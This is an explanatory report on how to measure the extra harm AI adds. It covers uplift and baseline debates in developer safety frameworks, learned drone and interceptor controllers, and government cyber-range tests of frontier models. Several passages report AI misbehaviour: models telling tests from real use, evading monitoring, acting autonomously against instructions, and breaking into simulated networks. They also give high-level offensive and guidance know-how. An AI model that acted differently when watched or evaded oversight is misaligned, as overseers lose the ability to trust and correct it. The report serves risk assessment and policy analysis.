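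Ratios can mislead even when they are finite. In a yard of 20 robots, even a perfect machine cannot raise the vandal's U above 5, or that of a professional who disables 12 robots unaided above 1.67. The ratio therefore tends to make AI look most dangerous when the least able people use it. A rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 also gives a U of 10, whereas a rise from 50 per cent to 100 per cent gives only 2. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

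U also roughly indicates how many accomplices the hunter replaces. If each vandal disables 4 robots and their efforts add up, disabling 14 takes four vandals, so the hunter saves one vandal from having to recruit three others. Researchers could check this directly, because Vaccaro and colleagues allow the unaided side to be a group. But an experiment with willing volunteers cannot show how many real accomplices would have refused.

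These experiments are hard to run well. Results depend on how much practice people get with the system, which tools it can use and how much computing power it has. Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they must use a safe substitute and show that success at it predicts success at similar tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results on the substitute should account for at least a quarter of the variation in results on those tasks. They also recommend enough participants to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a U of 5, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used inconsistent methods.

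### Before AI, or after the last release?

Vaccaro and colleagues compare AI with conventional tools, which increasingly include AI systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, contrasts two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

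There is a good case for the post-AI baseline. If one shop already sells robot hunters for the price of a bicycle, a second shop selling identical ones changes little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, adds minimal risk if it merely copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, adds that a fixed historical baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

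The trouble is that a moving baseline can hide steady growth. Suppose five models come out one after another, and each adds 20 per cent to the risk that existed just before its release. If the risk before AI was 100, it develops like this:

| Release | Total risk | Increase on the previous total | Increase on the risk before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
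| 4 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |

If each release increases the risk by 20 per cent, the risk after five releases is about 2.5 times its original level (1.2 to the power of five). A rule against adding more than 25 per cent would allow all five releases if developers compared each with the one before, but would block the second if they compared it with the world before AI. The fifth release adds about twice as much risk as the first, 41 per cent of the original level against 20 per cent, although both count as a 20 per cent increase.

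The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk, and calls the practice "bad risk management policy" for open-weight releases. Real risk may not grow so regularly, because a model that only matches its predecessor may add almost nothing, and defences improve too. But a developer who looks only at the third column of the table cannot tell whether the total is growing.

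A post-AI baseline helps a developer decide whether one more release adds meaningful risk, and a pre-AI baseline shows how much all releases together have raised the risk. Developers could easily report both. The conference paper recommends that they state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The right baseline also depends on who is using the machine. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's money, skills and equipment to the rungs of a ladder leading up to it. AI adds rungs, but a novice and a government start with different ladders. An AI system adds little for an actor who already has many people doing the same work.

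### Competitors as the baseline

By October 2025, several companies had also begun to use their competitors' models as a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

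Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Before weakening its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind added a clause in February 2025 and removed part of it that September.

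The companies reason that if a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, protecting an equally capable one achieves little. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, since a terrorist can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A company would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how good its protections are, which is hard to judge from outside.

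The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. A model that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people if more people use it, regardless of what other models do. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, a second such model could double the probability of an escape.

Other industries rarely make this kind of comparison. Williams and colleagues note that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does use a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor baseline can let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could happen even before competitors act,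 with each company behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Does marginal reasoning excuse too much?

Some critics reject the whole approach of measuring added harm. They argue that if a laboratory's poor security might start a pandemic, the existence of another equally careless laboratory is no excuse. They add that, with only a handful of leading AI developers, each must carry a sizeable share of the total risk. They also argue that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by dividing it into smaller steps.

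Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that the total risk cannot simply be divided among the developers. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 87.5 per cent. If any one of them withdrew, the chance would still be 75 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is only 12.5 percentage points.

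This is correct, but it helps the critics more than the defenders. Marginal reasoning accounts well for small independent risks but badly for large or shared ones. The three marginal risks here add up to only 37.5 of the 87.5 points of total risk, leaving 50 points unaccounted for. If the developers all relied on the same flawed technique, so that their systems would fail together or not at all, each one's marginal risk would be zero and the total would still be 50 per cent. If each system instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the marginal risks would add up to 2.94 points out of a total of 2.97.

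Meta's policy has a similar difficulty. Williams and colleagues report that it counted a model as critical only if a specified threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical. Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

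Another defence is that developers do not rely on marginal risk. They may believe that they improve the odds of a good outcome, for example by being more careful than their competitors. The critics answer that they object to a policy norm, regardless of any developer's private motives. A developer who faced a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe would also have a selfish reason to stop, provided the others stopped too. In the example, one withdrawal lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points and three lower it by 87.5, which is an argument for an agreement among developers.

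### When nobody wants the harm

Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the advantage that "a determined user" gains from a model. The uplift ratio therefore applies only when somebody wants the harm, so it cannot settle the orders test.

A guard told to smash the neighbour's lawnmower destroys one lawnmower with either a hammer or the robot hunter, so U is 1. By this measure the hunter adds no harm, although it has just destroyed a lawnmower that everyone at the firm wanted to leave alone. Testing the hunter by itself does not capture this harm if the researchers tell it to wreck lawnmowers, because that test only shows whether it can do so when told to. The firm needs to know how often it wrecks them when told to guard a yard.

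The orders test requires a rate, such as the number of unordered attacks per thousand nights. Sometimes this rate can be compared with a sensible baseline. If human guards damage a neighbour's property on 2 nights in a thousand and the hunter does so on 5, the hunter adds 3 nights of damage per thousand. However, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, rather than for new ones such as rogue AI. A world without AI has no rogue AI, so there is no earlier risk to subtract and the whole risk is marginal.

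Such a rate is also hard to measure because failures may be too rare to show up in a test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. CSIS separates what a model can enable someone to do from whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. These can differ, since people can misuse an obedient model to cause harm, and a disobedient model may be too weak to hurt anybody.

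### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities as those that carry a real risk of creating a "qualitatively new" threat with no close precedent. In September 2026, OpenAI used the framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

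At both the High and Critical levels, severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

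These levels partly overlap with the tests of ability, scale and cooperation. High mostly covers known kinds of harm that more people could do more often. Critical covers unprecedented harms, but also machines that replace the people who would otherwise do the work. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it could not be done with existing tools and without frontier AI at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost. A harm that was already possible can therefore count as new if AI makes it cheaper to carry out.

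The level also determines when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. Requiring them during development makes sense if a machine can do harm while its makers are still testing it, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Neither level depends on whether anyone wants the harm. OpenAI considers that when it chooses safeguards, separating a malicious user from a "misaligned model" that causes the harm autonomously. Refusing dangerous requests may stop the malicious user but does little about a model that acts without a request. For such a model, the framework suggests limiting what it can access, supervising its actions, or showing that it reliably follows instructions.

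OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal compliance, lists loss of control as a separate risk category. OpenAI describes the category's three tiers as largely exploratory. They are defined mainly by abilities, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans undetected, so a model could reach the top tier without ever having disobeyed anyone.

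## What can a neural-network controller do that a person at the controls cannot?

A robot hunter that cannot catch anything is harmless, whatever its score, and how well it catches things depends largely on its controller. Racing drones give the clearest measure of what a learned controller adds, because engineers can time them against champion pilots on the same course. Ukraine's interceptor drones provide a harsher test, because they destroy other robots.

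### The control loop

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that a team at Delft University of Technology built for a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi. Its single camera takes 90 pictures a second. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to a racing gate, and ordinary geometry turns the gate's corners into an estimate of the drone's position. Motion sensors, which take at least a thousand readings a second, track its movement between pictures. A second network takes the drone's estimated position and motion and sends a command to each motor. The process repeats as new sensor readings arrive.

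The second network sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. It has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with roughly ten thousand weights in total, and runs on a small processor in the drone. At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone travels less than 6 centimetres between commands.

The weights come from reinforcement learning in a simulator. In simplified form, a racing drone's score at each step is

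points = (distance to the next gate before the step) − (distance after it),

with deductions for crashing and for looking away from the gates. Trainers usually make later points count for slightly less, so a network scores more by covering the course sooner. With another robot in place of the gate, the same formula would reward a hunter for closing in.

No simulator matches a real drone exactly, so the Delft team varied the simulated drone's properties, such as its drag and motor response, by 40 or 50 per cent for most of its networks. A network that can fly all these variations has a good chance of flying the real drone. The simulator predicted real lap times well, but it was worse at predicting crashes because it did not reproduce the camera's errors.

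Long before this, in the early 2000s, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin evolved neural-network controllers for duels between simulated robots. A robot gained energy from food, spent it by moving, and won if it had more energy than its opponent when they collided. Their method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), kept the networks that did best, mutated and crossed them, and occasionally added a neuron or a connection. Two populations evolved against each other, so improvements in one made the duels harder for the other.

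In 2016 a group at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich had a real wheeled robot chase another. The pursuer's neural network classified each camera image by whether the prey was on the left, in the centre, on the right or out of sight, and the robot steered accordingly. The group had trained the network on labelled images, so it learned to find the prey but did not work out for itself how to hunt.

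### Learned control against engineers' equations

Before engineers used neural networks to fly drones fast, their usual method was optimal control. They wrote equations for how the drone moves, and a computer used them to plan a path and keep the drone on it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of this method with a learned controller on the same course. One version followed the fastest path a computer could calculate in advance. The other, contouring control, recalculated as it flew, balancing progress along a path against distance from it. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful attempts.

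| Test | Fastest planned path | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, used to build all three | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | none succeeded | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | none succeeded | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned controller was the slowest of the three in the simulator used to build them all, but it did best wherever the equations were slightly wrong, including in the real world. The planned path used all the motors' power all the time, so the drone had no spare power to correct errors. Earlier researchers had made that method succeed every time on a real drone, but only by holding back power, which raised the lap time to 6.12 seconds.

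Reinforcement learning's advantage over conventional control depends on the goal it is given, not simply on being better at finding solutions. When Song and colleagues trained a network to follow a planned path, it did so less closely than the conventional controller. The network beat the controller only when they scored it on progress through the gates and let training determine the path. Leaving the path open is useful in a race, but it also means that the designers do not choose the machine's method.

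### Delay, precision, radio and copying

A person racing a drone wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers by radio. In 2022 a team from the University of Zurich and Intel raced a drone called Swift against three such pilots. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, report a delay between sensing and acting of 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 28 metres a second, a drone flies 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.2 metres in 220. The gates in Abu Dhabi had openings 1.5 metres wide. Pilots get through such gates by planning ahead, but they cannot respond to a gust until the drone has flown several metres further.

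Swift also turned more tightly than the pilots, and its lap times varied less. One possible reason is that pilots plan up to about one gate ahead, while training can take account of points much further along the course. Swift also had motion sensors, whereas a pilot on the ground cannot feel the drone accelerate. But the pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 pictures a second to Swift's 30.

A hand-flown drone is useless without its radio link. Jamming can cut the video, the commands or both, but a neural-network controller on board can fly the drone without either. Human pilots can overcome distance more easily than jamming. In *We are launching new level of short-range air defense*, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov describes pilots in Kyiv, Lviv or abroad who have brought down targets hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. But flying from that far away requires a longer chain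 of equipment.

The machine's largest advantage over a champion pilot is that it can be copied. Song and colleagues trained their controller in minutes on an ordinary workstation, and anyone with the file can put the same skill into a thousand drones. Those drones will also have every weakness of the original.

### Races against people

Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, all of whom had won national or international titles. They had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper. Fifteen wins in 25 races is weak evidence that it was the better racer, since an evenly matched racer would win at least that many about one time in five. Its best race time is more impressive, half a second faster than any of the pilots'. Of its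 ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower.

The Delft drone's advantage in speed was much larger. In April 2025 it entered a knockout tournament against human pilots over two laps of an 11-gate indoor course. According to Bahnam and colleagues, it won its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a time. The fastest time recorded for a human pilot in the later rounds was 19.14 seconds. The drone won the tournament, though no time was recorded for either side in the final.

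The racing drone flew without satellite navigation or outside tracking equipment, but it had information in advance about what the gates looked like and roughly where they would be. Bahnam and colleagues describe matching the camera's pictures against a map of the gates, so Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* is misleading when it reports that the drone had no preloaded map of the course.

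A person won the next championship, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team at a research institute in Abu Dhabi, by five heats to four. *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that TII Racing had the fastest lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds. According to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Kim often let the drone lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim had also crashed during the contest but had been able to carry on.

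*Race to Recovery*, which reviewed the field in October 2026, called reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to controlling a vehicle at its physical limits, ahead of expert humans. This is right about speed, but Kim's win depended on things that a lap time does not measure, such as judging when to take a risk. Swift pushed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, because it had no information about its opponent.

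Tests with fighter aircraft have produced similar results, with less published detail. In August 2020 a learned controller from Heron Systems beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated gunfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor could. In 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board did not have to take over, but the Air Force published no score. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter in long-range practice combat and signal to the pilot when to fire.

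### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller drones that explode on impact. Ukraine increasingly destroys them with smaller interceptor drones. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that an interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, a Shahed as little as $35,000, and a Patriot missile more than $3 million. By March 2026, Ukraine's air force credited interceptors with a third of the aerial targets it destroyed. An air force officer later put the share at about 40 per cent, according to 24tv.ua's Russian-language report *Дроны-перехватчики сбивают почти половину "Шахедов"*.

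Most interceptions start with radar or with microphones that pick up the target's engine. A pilot flies the interceptor to the right part of the sky, finds the target on the video screen, and rams it or sets off an explosive close to it.

Learned guidance can take over in this last part of the flight. A neural network finds the target in the camera picture, and the drone steers by how the target moves across it. If its bearing stays constant while it grows larger, the two are on course to collide. If the bearing drifts left, the interceptor has to turn left. A rule long used in missiles, called proportional navigation, sets the sideways acceleration:

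a = N × V × ω,

where V is the speed at which the two are closing, ω is how fast the bearing is turning in radians per second, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. With N at 3, a closing speed of 40 metres a second and a bearing turning at 0.1 radians a second, the interceptor must accelerate sideways at 12 metres per second squared, slightly more than the pull of gravity. An engineer can write this rule in one line. The difficult part is recognising a small grey shape against cloud, and that is where a neural network helps most. If jamming cuts the video at this point, a pilot is blind, while a drone with its own guidance can finish the attack.

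In June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a system that he said automates 95 per cent of an interception. In his description, reported in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the operator watches the targets, picks one and orders the strike, and the drone then flies to the target, recognises it and locks on. Fedorov said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. He gave no hit rate, and he was praising a product that a government programme had supported.

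Published hit rates come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to sound confident, and the rates do not all measure the same thing. The later ones cover all air defences combined, including fighter jets. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* and *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026) give the figures for the jet-powered drones that Russia began sending in large numbers in late summer.

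| Period | Official figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Over 60% success | President Zelensky | Interceptor drones |
| February 2026 | Over 1,500 drones destroyed in about 6,300 flights | Commander-in-chief Syrskyi | Interceptor drones |
| September 2026 | About 55% of 2,730 jet-powered drones | President Zelensky | All air defences |
| Three months to October 2026 | Nearly 60% of one jet-powered model | General Staff | All air defences |
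| December 2026 | At least 80% of jet-powered drones, 95–100% of ordinary Shaheds | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi | All air defences |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Destroying 1,500 drones in 6,300 flights is a success rate of about 24 per cent, far below 60 per cent. Zelensky may have counted only flights in which the interceptor found a target. Even at the lower rate, if every flight used up an interceptor, destroying one drone would take 4.2 interceptors and cost $12,600 to $21,000, still less than the price of a Shahed.

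Makers' figures mostly describe the drones themselves. The Sting, from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, reportedly flies at over 300 kilometres an hour and reaches about 25 kilometres, but these figures are little guide to how often it hits its target. Faster targets have already forced makers to build new models. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that jet-powered drones can cut the time a mobile gun crew has to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

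Most of the savings came from cheap airframes and human pilots rather than neural networks. A commander known as Phoenix, whose unit is among Ukraine's most effective with interceptors, told Military Times in March 2026 that his pilots mostly flew by hand. "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working," he said. Ukraine does not yet defend its cities with large swarms of interceptors commanded by one person. Fedorov did not say how many drones one operator could run, and the operator in his account still selects each target. The officer quoted by 24tv.ua said that denser Russian attacks required more crews.

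### A robot dog and a beach ball

A controller is useless until someone connects it to a machine, which can take a specialist. In August 2025 Anthropic tested how much its AI model Claude helped people do this (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The company randomly divided eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Each team had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first under manual control and then on its own.

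The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. Claude's team once told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot before it hit anyone.

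With only two teams, one able programmer could account for much of the difference. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so those without it found the work unusually hard. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. The four tasks that both human teams had finished took the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with it 181. The new model averaged under ten minutes over three trials. The model available in 2025 could not do these tasks alone.

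Opus 4.7 still could not bring the ball back. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly in the right direction, but corrected its errors badly. People with a hand controller could nudge the ball back after some practice. Ilie and colleagues did not test whether the model could build the low-level controller that moves the robot's legs, which the manufacturer had already supplied. The experiment provides little evidence about how well a machine can move, but it suggests that the owner of a robot hunter may soon not need a programmer.

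### What the controller leaves to people

The Delft network sets only the speed of the drone's motors. People entered the drone in the race, charged its batteries and repaired it after crashes. After a repair, they flew it with one of their slower, safer networks to measure the camera's new angle. Such a network does not control a factory, and whether it has a goal of its own is a separate question.

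War makes this dependence much larger. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council, and front-line units were receiving more than 1,500 a day that winter. An industry representative told 24tv.ua that half a million people work directly in the country's defence industry. Phoenix wanted better radar more than better drones, because a pilot cannot chase a target that nobody has detected. He also complained about batteries in freezing weather and tired operators on night shifts. A learned controller might relieve the operators, but it cannot make batteries or decide what the war is for.

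Controllers also fail when conditions differ from their training. Swift's vision system could fail if the lighting changed the look of the course. The Delft drone could finish with half its pictures corrupted, but the controller that won its time trial crashed in two of seven flights because hard turns pushed its motion sensor past its limit. The drone also could not detect other drones, and flew into one when four raced at once. The robot dog had similar trouble because Claude's team had trained its program to recognise a green ball, and the ball was on green artificial grass.

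In war, unlike in a race, an enemy looks for such weaknesses. Decoys made of foam and plywood account for about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks, and some Russian drones carry infrared lights to blind the pilots chasing them. A person can learn about a new decoy from a colleague, but if a network mistakes the decoy for a Shahed, every copy will keep making that mistake until someone retrains it. Patriot's misclassification led to deaths even though a crew was there to question it, and six seconds would leave a crew even less time to do so.

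### Ability and scale

On the race track, learned controllers have done things that no person has done by hand, but setting a lap time harms no one. In Ukraine, the operators have other ways to destroy the targets that the interceptors destroy. Pilots ram Shaheds with hand-flown drones. Crewed fighters can bring down even the jet-powered drones, which come closest to being too fast for people. Drapatyi said that F-16s bring down 40 per cent of them. Jamming can stop a pilot from steering the last few hundred metres by radio, but an attacker can instead use a drone that trails an optical cable. The interceptors therefore fail the ability test.

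The machine does better on the scale test, although the evidence is thinner than the skill of racing drones might suggest. A security firm that wanted a thousand hand-driven hunters would need a thousand drivers, whereas with a learned controller it would need one file and enough people to load, charge and mend the machines. Fedorov did not say that his 95 per cent referred to the operator's time, but if it did, one person could start 20 interceptions in the time that one takes by hand. Each interception would still need a drone costing $3,000 to $5,000.

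## How much do AI systems add to what attackers can do?

Anyone who has a program that breaks into computers can copy it for almost nothing, whereas an interceptor drone costs thousands of dollars. AI is therefore likely to add most to computer attacks and much less to biological ones, which require someone to do delicate laboratory work by hand. The measurements so far support this, although they leave large gaps in both fields.

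### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that researchers build for people or programs to break into. Nobody depends on its computers, so attacking them harms no one. The researchers give the attacker a starting point and a goal, such as control of a particular machine, and record how far it gets.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for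 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes further tests that spring, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

The Last Ones was easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. AISI had planted weaknesses that led from one step of the attack to the next. The models started with access to the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside.

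AISI also estimates the length of tasks that the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find the model's limit.

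### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger protection and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two of that year's models had solved it.

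GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers gave the models only a goal, and the models did their own security research to reach it, forming and testing hypotheses and building the tools they lacked.

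GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so at the 95 per cent confidence level its true success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs were against the same one.

AISI listed several ways its test was easier than a real attack. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection but had no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, as they should have had to. AISI explained that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without any login details (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and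 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

Other differences may make the result an underestimate. AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

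AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, so Zero Energy gives no uplift ratio, but the price gives a rough idea of scale. A median run cost $168, which would buy about an hour and forty minutes of a human specialist's time at $100 an hour. A budget of $10,000 would pay for 59 such runs, and an attacker with enough computing power could start them all on the same evening.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

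OpenAI had already reached its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

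On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, and two days later it released the model with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a browser and an operating system that both had extra protection. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

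OpenAI was judging its own product, which could have biased the result in either direction. A Critical rating makes the model look powerful, but it also required the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release.

An outside test had more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges Irregular graded Easy, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite. Its higher score on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones suggests that people are poor at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

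This does not necessarily contradict a rating that depends on hardened targets, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI counted a browser and an operating system with strong protection, whereas Irregular seems to have reserved "fully hardened" for something tougher. The first condition also requires success against many such systems, not all of them. According to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers thought their later results supported the conclusion that both Astra models were Critical.

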